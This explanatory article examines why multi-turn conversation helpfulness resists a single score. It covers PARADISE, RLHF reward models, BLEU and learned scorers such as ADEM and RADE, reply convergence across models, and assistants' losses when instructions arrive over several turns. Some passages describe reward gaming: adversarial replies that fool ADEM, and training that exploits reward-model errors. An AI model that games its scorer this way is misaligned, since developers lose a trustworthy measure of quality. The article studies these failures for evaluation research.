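# Why the helpfulness of a multi-turn conversation is hard to capture in one score

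## How a conversation is turned into a score

Dialogue evaluation is the practice of judging how well a machine holds a conversation. A conversation is a series of turns, and each turn is one message by one speaker. The judgement is usually a scalar score, a single number for a reply or a whole conversation, which lets anyone rank two replies or two conversations. Developers use these scores to check whether a new system beats an old one. They also use them to train assistants like ChatGPT by rewarding replies that score well, so this training does not reward qualities that the score misses.

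What counts as a good dialogue depends on what the system is for. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019) add in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* that even people who settle on a definition may not know how to measure it. A score may go wrong because it is based on too little of the conversation, such as one reply out of twenty. The remedy is then to score more of the conversation, but that will not help if the problem is using a single number at all.

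### Task-oriented and open-ended dialogue

A task-oriented dialogue has a goal that someone can write down in advance. A caller wants an evening train from Turin to Milan, and the conversation has succeeded if the caller ends up with one. *τ-bench* (2024), a test for customer-service assistants, automates the check completely. A language model plays the customer (a user simulator), the assistant changes orders or bookings in a database, and at the end a program computes

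r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome, and r_output is 1 if the assistant's messages contained all the information the customer needed. *Counsel* (2026) gives the example of a price to pay. Each factor is otherwise 0, so one failure makes the whole reward 0, and nobody has to judge the conversation to compute it.

The reward also doesn't reflect the customer's opinion. An assistant can earn a 1 whether it asks for the same order number once or four times. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) used a survey alongside the database check. Participants rated the assistant on several qualities after the conversation.

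An open-ended conversation, such as a chat about a film or a request for advice on a difficult colleague, has no final state to compare with a correct answer. In *Open-Domain Conversational Agents*, Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020) write that such conversation has no natural reward. Developers have used its length and the frequency of return visits as substitutes, but Roller and colleagues object that these reflect habit more than the quality of the exchange. The desired length also depends on the type of system. According to Deriu and colleagues, the ideal booking dialogue takes as few exchanges as possible, while designers of social chatbots want long conversations.

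The division is less clear than it was. Soudani, Petcu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Recent Advances in Conversational Data Generation*, treat information-seeking as a separate type and observe that large language models are blurring the boundaries between all the types. One assistant may now book a flight and advise on what to see in the same conversation.

### Ways of rating

Where no program can check the outcome, people have to judge it, or a language model prompted to judge in their place (an LLM judge). A Likert rating is an absolute rating on a fixed scale, usually 1 to 5. A pairwise comparison is a choice of the better of two replies or conversations. Raters can do either at turn level, judging each reply separately, or at conversation level, judging the whole exchange once. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tried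 the combinations on short chats in which each side spoke six times:

| | One system at a time | Two systems compared |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-level | After each reply, the rater marks whether it is engaging, human-like or interesting | After each message, the rater picks one of two replies, and the chat continues from the chosen one |
| Conversation-level | At the end, the rater scores the partner from 1 to 5 | The rater reads two finished conversations and picks the better speaker |

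The wording of the question depends on whether raters are judging a single turn or a whole conversation. Smith and colleagues asked raters judging a turn which next response they would prefer in a long conversation, and asked those judging a whole conversation, "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" No format proved best for every pair of systems.

It also matters whether the rater is a participant, who knows what they wanted from the conversation, or an outside reader, who has to infer it from the text. Outside readers can, however, judge old conversations again, which makes it easier to compare a new system with earlier ones. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) relied on outside readers to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models, and acknowledged that these labelers might misjudge what the user meant.

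The quality that raters judge in assistants is usually called helpfulness. People who collect the ratings use the word to mean, roughly, how well a reply gives the user what they really wanted, accurately and without padding. This definition is close to the description of the top grade in the rating instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) largely left the meaning to its crowdworkers' intuition.

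### Correlation and agreement

Rank correlation measures how far two scores put the same items in the same order. Take five replies that readers rank A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and an automatic score that ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four of the replies are one place off. Spearman's formula squares the differences in rank, adds them up (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4) and gives

ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.8

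Rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are barely related. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe et al., 2016) used it to test whether automatic metrics, several borrowed from machine translation, tracked human ratings of replies.

Inter-annotator agreement measures how far raters give the same label beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two raters each call 80 of 100 replies helpful, and their labels match on 80 replies. Two people handing out labels at random in those proportions would already match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa removes the part that chance explains:

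κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

Many papers report only the raw percentage of agreement. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, and Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. If chance alone would produce a match half the time, as in a choice between two replies, those figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45 and 0.26. Wang and colleagues report 0.89, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. But they calculated it after removing outlying ratings and the items on which raters differed most, so it describes only the cleaned data.

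### PARADISE, an early single score

In the 1990s, researchers comparing two telephone agents for train times ran into a problem. Agent A confirmed each detail with an explicit question. Agent B slipped its confirmation into the next question. Agent A completed more calls successfully and took about twice as long, and nobody could say which of the two facts mattered more. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed a formula to settle such cases:

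Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

The first term is task success. Walker and colleagues used kappa to measure how well the facts that agent and caller exchanged (cities, part of the day, departure time) matched a key for the task, rather than how well two raters agreed. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number used to repair misunderstandings. N puts kappa and the costs on one scale by subtracting each measure's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

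The proposal's new idea was to use user satisfaction to set the remaining terms, the weights α and wᵢ. Callers fill in a survey, and a linear regression finds the weights that make success and costs best predict their answers.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented figures for sixteen callers, eight per agent. The regression gave task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. They left out the number of utterances because it nearly duplicated the number of repairs. Agent A had higher average success than Agent B (0.83 against 0.66) but needed 27 repair utterances per call, against about 10 for B. Agent A's success was 0.24 standard deviations above the average and its repairs were 0.69 above, so its performance score was 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 ≈ −0.44. Agent B scored 0.44, so it ranked higher despite its lower task success, but with so few callers the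 difference was not statistically significant.

The formula presupposes a good deal:

- Someone can write the key, which confines the method to tasks. Every outcome that matches the key also counts as equally good, and Walker and colleagues concede that the measure gives no credit for suggesting an express over a local train.
- Success and costs simply add up. Ten extra repairs do the same damage whether or not the caller gets the right train. Walker and colleagues assumed this because the factors appeared independent, and allowed that later data might show otherwise.
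- Satisfaction is the right yardstick, and one set of weights serves every caller.

They also warned against applying the weights to other agents or tasks without new evidence. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, still calls PARADISE a common baseline but reports that it is now used less in practice because newer chatbots are too complex for it.

### From ratings to training

Once Walker and colleagues had their weights, they could predict satisfaction without surveying anyone again. Developers make the same substitution when they train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They gather human judgements, fit a model that predicts them, and then use the model's predictions in place of further human judgements.

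It starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers first collect preferences: people compare candidate replies to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine replies at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The developers then fit a reward model, a model that takes in a prompt and a reply and returns a scalar score. What connects a pair of replies to a pair of scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

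P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives reply A a score of 1.2 and reply B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that A will win 73% of comparisons. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference. If the difference were 0, the model would predict an even split, and if it were 2, the model would predict that A wins 88% of the time.

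Fitting the model means choosing scores that make the observed choices probable. The penalty for each pair is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. If the rater picked B, fitting lowers A's score and raises B's.

Bai and colleagues found that when a reward model was trained only on helpfulness comparisons, its probabilities were close to how often crowdworkers chose each reply. They trusted the probabilities only for replies like those in the data, and found serious failures when training pushed replies towards much higher scores.

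In the last stage, the assistant writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score when the assistant drifted from the starting model, to limit how much it exploited the reward model's errors. In their set-up, each episode ended after one prompt and one reply.

The prompt may include earlier turns, but a preference between two candidates for the next reply, given the same preceding conversation, is still a single-turn preference. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that developers normally collect a preference only on the final prompt of a conversation. He also describes RLHF as only one part of current training. Another part rewards answers that a program can verify, for example in mathematics, as in the earlier case of booking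 a train. Preference scores matter most where no such check exists.

### What one number has to combine

To give a conversation a single score, an evaluator has to weigh qualities against each other, combine turns, and combine different people's judgments. Considering more of the conversation can help with combining turns, but it does not by itself determine how to weigh accuracy against brevity or whose opinion counts.

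PARADISE used regression to set how much each quality counted. Wang and colleagues tell their raters to put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and to use length and difficulty of language mostly to break ties. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) gave raters explicit numerical weights, equal for helpfulness and suitable length, and asked which reply fitted those weights better. When raters simply pick the better reply, they weigh the qualities in their heads, and the reward model receives only their choice. In Lambert's view, modelling preferences at best compresses many dimensions into one.

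A rater who scores a whole conversation judges its turns together, by overall impression. Anyone who starts with ratings of individual turns needs a rule for combining them. Smith and colleagues tried both averaging the ratings and declaring the system that won more turns the winner of the conversation. *τ-bench* avoids the problem by grading mainly the final state. The basic method of training on single-turn preferences scores each reply separately and doesn't combine the scores.

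Ratings from several people also have to be combined by some rule, and the choice of rule can change the result. Wang and colleagues collect three to five ratings for each pair of replies, on a scale from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They keep the three ratings that agree most, average them and round to a whole number. If two raters slightly prefer the second reply and one slightly prefers the first, the ratings 1, 1 and −1 average to a third, which rounds to 0. This is a tie, and Wang and colleagues leave ties out of reward-model training. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* used a majority vote among three raters, which would make the second reply the winner.

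## Many different replies can be right

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have tried to score replies automatically by comparing each one with a reference reply, which a person wrote for the same context (everything said before the reply). But one context allows many good replies, and these may have nothing in common. Researchers call this the one-to-many problem.

Liu and colleagues give the example of two friends planning an evening. One suggests a movie. In the reference reply, the other says they hate movies and want to do something active. A chatbot instead accepts the suggestion and mentions that a film about Turing is out. Both replies are sensible, but they share no words, so the chatbot's scores 0 on BLEU, for years the most widely used metric in research on open-ended dialogue.

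### How BLEU counts overlap

BLEU comes from machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The precision pₙ is the share of the reply's n-grams that also appear in the reference, and a repeated n-gram counts no more often than the reference contains it. The usual version combines the precisions up to some length N:

BLEU-N = b × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The factor b lowers the score of a reply that is shorter than the reference. In the cinema example, p₁ is 0, so the product is 0 whatever the value of b. If the reference is "the shop opens at nine" and the reply is "the shop opens at ten", four of the five words match, and so do three of the four adjacent word pairs. The lengths are equal, so b is 1 and BLEU-2 is √(0.8 × 0.75) ≈ 0.77, a high score for a reply that gets the opening time wrong.

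Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* why word matching works better for translation than for conversation. A sentence has only a few reasonable translations, so a good one will probably resemble the reference. A turn in a conversation allows a much wider range of reasonable replies.

To test how closely automatic scores match human judgment, Liu and colleagues took 20 contexts from Twitter and 20 from support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Each context had five replies: one by a person, three by dialogue systems and one random line from elsewhere in the data. Volunteers rated how appropriate each reply was from 1 to 5. BLEU-2 had a Spearman correlation with their ratings of about 0.36 on Twitter and 0.04 on Ubuntu. When they split the 23 raters they had kept into two random halves, the two halves' ratings correlated at about 0.95.

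The 0.95 is inflated because each half averages the ratings of eleven or twelve people, and because random replies are easy to rate low. The 0.36 for BLEU is also inflated. It fell to 0.20 when Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words, so part of it had come from matches that carry little meaning. On a larger set of 4,104 Twitter replies, Lowe and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.04.

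High word overlap with a reference seems to be good evidence that a reply is fine, but low overlap is weak evidence that it is bad. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogues in Latent Space with Next Sentence Prediction*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023) picked the 200 machine replies that overlapped most with their references, and raters judged all of them good. They also picked 600 replies with very low overlap, and raters judged 400 of those good.

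Comparing meanings instead of words helps only a little. Liu and colleagues also tested metrics that represent each word as a list of numbers (an embedding), so that words with related meanings get similar numbers. These metrics correlated with the ratings at about 0.2 on Twitter, and none correlated significantly on Ubuntu. In one conversation, a user had never felt sadder, and the metrics gave a high score to a reply that was "just so happy for you". Liu and colleagues suspect that "happy" has a similar embedding to "welcome", a word in the reference. Better embeddings could fix that error but not the cinema example, where the reference turns the film down and the chatbot accepts it. Even a metric that captured the meaning of both replies perfectly would still score them as different.

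### Collecting more references

An obvious repair is to write down more of the good replies. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) did this in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*. They score a reply y against a set of references R and keep only the best match:

score(y, R) = max d(y, r), taken over every reference r in R

Here d can be any similarity metric, such as BLEU. In one of their examples, an emergency caller reports a break-in, and the operator in the original reference asks when it happened. The operator could equally ask whether anyone is hurt or anything is missing, or promise to send someone. With the maximum, a reply has to resemble only one of these, whereas an average would penalise it for differing from the rest.

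Crowdworkers wrote four extra reference replies for each of 6,740 contexts from a collection of everyday conversations. Gupta and colleagues then compared automatic scores with human ratings on 500 replies. BLEU-2's Spearman correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.03 with one reference to 0.21 with five. With one reference, replies written by people had a lower average BLEU-2 score than replies from three of the four dialogue systems (0.051, against 0.066 for the best system). With several references, people scored higher than the best system, at 0.164 against 0.106.

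A correlation of 0.21 is still low. Five references are a small sample of what an operator might say, and each comparison still depends on shared words. Collecting more references may not help much, because the correlations levelled off at about eight. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that four to eight references cover the possible replies well enough. If they are right, most of the remaining gap must come from the word matching. They also note that the number needed varies, since "Would you like to dance?" has fewer plausible answers than "What did you do yesterday?"

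### When the task limits the choice

Measuring word overlap with a reference reply should work better where fewer replies are acceptable. In many task-oriented systems, one component decides what to say and another only puts it into words. If the second component is told to state that the food should be Chinese, it might produce "I am looking for a Chinese restaurant". This task is close to translation. The content is already decided, so acceptable replies differ mostly in wording.

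In *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation*, Sharma, El Asri and colleagues (2017) tested the idea on two restaurant datasets. METEOR, an overlap metric that also accepts synonyms and paraphrases, had Spearman correlations of 0.30 and 0.35 with human ratings, compared with 0.19 on Twitter and 0.06 on Ubuntu in the study by Liu and colleagues.

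BLEU did not show this improvement. Its Spearman correlation was −0.32 on one dataset and not significantly different from zero on the other. Sharma and colleagues attribute the negative figure to the dataset having only one reference per item. The ratings may also have contributed, since most sentences got the top score of 5, which left few real differences to rank. The study therefore supports the general idea but does not show that BLEU is a reliable measure for booking systems.

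### Training a scorer

Instead of fixing a formula for similarity, researchers can train a model to predict human ratings. Lowe and colleagues did so with ADEM. A neural network turns the context, the reference and the reply into vectors c, r and y, and the score is

score = (cᵀMy + rᵀNy − α) / β

The matrices M and N determine how the reply should relate to the context and to the reference. Training adjusts them until the scores come close to human ratings, and the constants α and β put the scores on roughly a 1-to-5 scale. On Lowe and colleagues' 616 held-out Twitter replies, ADEM had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with human ratings, while BLEU-2 had 0.05. A version that used only the context reached 0.37, and one that used only the reference reached 0.35. A scorer could apparently omit the reference and lose fairly little of its correlation with human ratings.

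Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) then tried to fool ADEM, and describe the results in *Re-evaluating ADEM*. They used Twitter conversations whose final replies people had rated 4 or higher on average:

| Reply given to ADEM | Average score |
|---|---|
| The human reply | 2.75 |
| The human reply with its words in reverse order | 2.75 |
| The context repeated back | 3.03 |
| "fantastic! how are you?", whatever the context | 3.18 |

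The formula is part of the explanation. Once the context and reference are fixed, the score is a linear function of the reply's vector. If two very different replies correctly get a 4, every vector on the straight line between theirs also gets a 4. So the formula cannot give both good replies a high score and give a low score to a bad reply whose vector lies on that line.

These results are compatible with the correlation of 0.43, because Lowe and colleagues tested ADEM on replies from people and ordinary dialogue systems. A scorer can rank those replies fairly well and still fail on replies designed to fool it. The failures become serious when developers train a system to maximise the score, because training pushes the system towards such replies.

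Later scorers kept the reference but relied on it less. RUBER, from 2018, combines a reply's similarity to the reference with its relatedness to the context, and needs no human ratings for training. *RADE* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) goes further. It takes the context, a human reply and the candidate, and predicts a score for both replies. The human reply is a point of comparison, and the candidate can score higher. The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings on the three datasets that Shi and colleagues collected, and includes GRADE, a scorer that uses no reference.

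| Scorer | Chit-chat | Empathetic conversation | Chat in an assigned persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| RUBER | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| GRADE | 0.43 | 0.57 | about 0 |
| RADE, general training only | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| RADE, also trained on each dataset | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

GRADE does well on two datasets but fails on the third, which Shi and colleagues attribute to its dependence on its training data. The 0.85 for RADE also somewhat overstates its performance, because RADE was trained on ratings from the same dataset, and the raters, like RADE, saw the human reply and its score while they worked. On two sets of ratings it was not trained on, RADE's correlation was about 0.47, and on one of them a competing scorer reached 0.52.

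### What preference comparisons solve

A rater can compare two replies without a reference answer. In the cinema example, the rater can prefer either the enthusiastic reply or the refusal, and neither loses for differing from a stored answer. This solves the original problem but introduces a smaller one, because the rater usually has to pick a winner even when both replies are equally good.

The Bradley–Terry model can represent a tie by giving two replies equal scores. If a hundred raters split evenly between the replies, the average penalty is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.81 when they differ by 1, so fitting moves the scores together. But developers seldom have a hundred raters per pair. With a single label, the penalty keeps falling as the winner's lead grows, from 0.69 at equal scores to 0.05 at a lead of 3. Only opposite choices on similar pairs elsewhere in the data can counteract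 this widening. Leaving ties out of the training data, as Wang and colleagues do, removes the examples in which two replies should score the same.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, tests for this with 102 questions that have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scoring correct ones. The leading models scored between about 67 and 91 out of 100. The model with the best overall score on the benchmark got 81 on these questions, and nine other models did better on them.

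The test is fairly lenient. A reward model that gives "red" a 3, "green" a 2 and "brown" a 0 passes, although its scores imply that people would choose red over green 73% of the time. The questions also have short factual answers, and deciding which replies are equally good is much harder for advice or a story. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) later used the benchmark but dropped these questions because they do not fit an evaluation with one right reply and three wrong ones.

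For *Artificial Hivemind*, which looked at more open-ended requests, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and 25 human comparisons for each of 500 pairs. They checked how well reward models and LLM judges matched these human judgments. The correlations were clearly lower when they kept only replies of similar quality, and they were also lower where raters disagreed most.

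Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models give different scores to replies that people like equally well. The drop in correlation is only indirect evidence for this, because even a good scorer's correlation normally falls when the items being ranked are nearly equal and chance accounts for more of their order. A more direct test would measure the score gaps between replies that people rate the same. *RewardBench 2* does roughly this, but only for easy questions.

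### Whether preference training narrows the range

Even a reward model that handled ties perfectly would not encourage variety, because it scores one reply at a time and variety is a property of many replies together. If an assistant compares time to a river for every user who asks for a metaphor, each answer can earn the highest score. Showing the reward model more of the conversation would not reveal the repetition, because it happens across conversations with different people.

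Training can also turn a slight preference into a near-certainty. How far it does so depends on β, the weight that developers give to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives replies A and B equally often. With the standard penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the best trade-off between reward and penalty makes the odds of A over B equal to

e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

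A score difference of 1 in A's favor again means that 73% of raters should prefer A. An assistant trained with β = 1 then gives A 73% of the time. With β = 0.25, it gives A 98% of the time, so the minority who prefer B rarely see it. Real training may not reach this optimum, but it moves the assistant toward it.

It is harder to establish whether this has happened in practice. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They used embeddings to measure similarity, with unrelated replies scoring between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, replies by the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a self-help page, two models from the same company both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth,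 Transform Yourself."

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that unrelated replies are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and some vocabulary. Among answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So some convergence remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

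Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some answers dominate. In their sample of newer models, 80.5% of metaphors about time involved a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but decided not to use them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

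Neither study isolates preference training as the cause, which would require comparing the same model before and after that training. Jiang and colleagues leave the question open, listing training text, alignment and contamination with machine-written data among the possible causes.

Whatever the cause, the models can still produce other answers. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request, for example by telling the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés. Across twelve topics, the strongest rewordings cut the most common idea's share of classifiable replies from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not test whether the less common replies were as good.

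## A reply's quality depends on what was said before

Suppose a user asks, "What should I cook tonight?" and an assistant replies, "Peanut noodles. They take fifteen minutes." Whether that reply is good depends on the earlier turns.

| Earlier in the conversation | The same reply now |
|---|---|
| The user said they had little time | Is good |
| The user said their son is allergic to peanuts | Forgets a constraint |
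| The assistant suggested peanut noodles and the user asked for another idea | Repeats a rejected suggestion |
| The assistant said peanut noodles take an hour | Contradicts an earlier reply |
| The assistant assumed there was peanut butter in the house and the user said there was none | Ignores a correction |

A scorer that receives only the last message and the reply has the same input in all five rows, so it has to give the same score. If people rate the reply 5 in the first conversation and 1 in the second, and the two conversations are equally common, the best compromise is 3, which is two points off in both.

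This problem comes from scoring a reply on too little of the conversation. A single number could still work if it depended on the context as well as the reply, and reward models can receive the earlier turns as part of the prompt. But that only helps if the scorer uses those turns properly.

### Splitting an instruction across turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse assistants do when the information they need arrives over several turns. They took instructions from existing tests and split each one into pieces. One arithmetic problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then mentions the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. The answer is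 5 hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour after melting. An assistant that answers before it hears about the melting will probably say 3 hours.

Laban and colleagues used a language model to propose how to split each instruction into pieces. To check that no information was lost, they put all the pieces in one message, both in order and shuffled, and rejected any instruction whose score fell below 80% of the original. They also reviewed every split by hand.

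GPT-4o-mini played the user. At each turn it chose the piece of the instruction that best fitted the conversation and reworded it slightly. The assistant was not told that more information was coming. The conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or the user ran out of pieces, and the assistant's best attempt counted as its score. Counting the best attempt favours the split version, since an assistant that gets the whole instruction at once has only one attempt.

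The experiment covered 15 models and about 600 instructions, with ten runs of each. Four of the six tasks have right or wrong answers: writing code, querying a database, calling software tools and solving arithmetic problems. For the other two, BLEU scored captions for tables, and an LLM judge scored summaries of several documents. GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100 were fairly typical:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
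|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Arithmetic | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Every model did worse on every task when the pieces came one at a time, and the average drop was 39%. The rewording explains little of this drop, because models kept 95% of their original score when all the reworded pieces came in one message. The scores of o3 and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason at length before answering, dropped about as much as the rest.

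### Aptitude and reliability

An average can fall because an assistant can no longer solve some problems, or because it now solves them only some of the time. Laban and colleagues separated the two by comparing the ten runs of each instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

They illustrate this with a model that solves nine out of ten instructions every time and never solves the tenth, for an average of 90. If it later solves six every time and the other four never, its average and aptitude both drop to 60, while its unreliability stays at 0. If it instead solves each of the original nine in only six or seven runs out of ten, its average also drops to 60, but its aptitude stays at 90 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 90.

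The actual results were closer to the second case. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. A model's good and bad runs on the same split instruction scored about 50 points apart.

These measures exaggerate the contrast when answers are either right or wrong. An instruction that a model solves in eight out of ten runs scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability, and so does one that it solves in only two. A model can therefore become much worse at a task without its aptitude score falling, as long as it still succeeds occasionally.

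The variation between runs is hard to remove, though. Language models pick their words partly at random, and developers can turn this randomness down. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions fell from 18 to 3, but on split instructions it was still about 30, even with the simulated user also at its lowest setting. Laban and colleagues think a one-word difference in an early turn can change the direction of the rest of the conversation.

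### Two pieces are enough

Few people reveal one small fact per message, so Laban and colleagues also tried coarser splits. They divided each of 31 instructions into two pieces, then three, and so on up to eight. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with the complete instruction, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. Its aptitude fell from 100 to 87 with two pieces.

Laban and colleagues conclude that splitting an instruction into two pieces is enough to cause the problem and that splitting it further makes little difference, though GPT-4o's rise from 49 to 71 suggests that it makes some difference. In the version published in 2026, they add that these 31 instructions were more complex than most because each had to contain exactly eight pieces. Performance may drop less when a simple request is split in two.

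More turns don't always make replies worse. GPT-4o scored 40.9 on BLEU when it translated a German document given to it two sentences at a time, and 35.9 when it got the whole document at once. A new sentence largely doesn't change the translation of the earlier ones, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

### The assistant's own earlier replies

The context includes the assistant's own earlier replies, and these seem to be part of why later ones go wrong. In the code and arithmetic tasks, conversations scored 31 on average when the assistant first tried to answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. Laban and colleagues suspect that early answers contain guesses about missing details, which the assistant then relies on too heavily. The difference in scores doesn't prove this, since the instructions that draw early answers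 may differ in other ways.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o averaged 91 on four tasks when all the pieces came in a single opening message. It averaged 77 when the user revealed them one at a time and then repeated the full list at the end. The last message contained everything the assistant needed in both cases, so the earlier turns must have lowered the score.

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations from the same test and replaced each of the assistant's replies before the last with "Acknowledged". They kept the user's messages and had the model write its final answer again. Across five models, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it rose by 0.22 for tool calls and fell by 0.13 for code, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are useful. In the tasks with right or wrong answers, the edit turned 51% of failed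 conversations into successes and 15% of successful ones into failures.

Some of those reversals are probably due to chance. Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time, then repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects. Of those 60, 17 did not give the same kind of result in all three runs. Still, deleting the assistant's replies clearly does not always improve a conversation, because some of them help.

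### How realistic the test is

Laban and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test rather than a measurement of ordinary conversations. Their simulated user states the goal in the first message, reveals something new at every turn and has always given all the necessary information by the end. Real users misunderstand terms, give up in frustration or want things nobody can provide. The tasks are all in English, and all are analytical, so the results may not apply to creative writing.

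They believe the losses in real use are probably larger. The losses could also be smaller, because a real user can notice a wrong answer and explain what is wrong with it, while the simulated user moves on to the next piece.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the pieces came in random order, which can produce nonsense such as changing a variable before it is defined. Laban and colleagues say the simulator picked whichever piece suited the conversation. They also wrote the pieces to make sense in any order and tested them shuffled, so the order is unlikely to explain most of the fall.

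### Results on newer models

Laban has since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of the original tasks and ran them on eight models. Accuracy averaged 91.7% when the instruction came in one message and 55.4% when it came over several turns. Two of the newer models show how much this depends on the task:

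| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, several turns | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96% | 93% | 97% | 88% |
| Arithmetic | 95% | 77% | 95% | 65% |
| Database | 94% | 43% | 94% | 42% |
| Tool calls | 87% | 41% | 95% | 51% |

Five of the eight models, from several developers, solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks. Models of such different ability would not normally get such similar scores, so something in the test may be limiting them. Chen and colleagues scored only the final reply, whereas Laban and colleagues counted the best attempt, so comparing their figures doesn't show whether models have improved since 2025.

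They were mainly interested in what happens when users change their minds. In one conversation, a user buying four bags suggests two instead and then drops the idea, so the total should stay at $300. Across all the tasks, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 47.4% when the user raised and rejected a change like this. Part of that drop comes from the longer conversation, since two clarifying questions that changed nothing lowered accuracy to 51.0%. But the new errors often contained the value the user had rejected. When the user accepted the change, accuracy was 49.9%, and the wrong answers often contained the old value.

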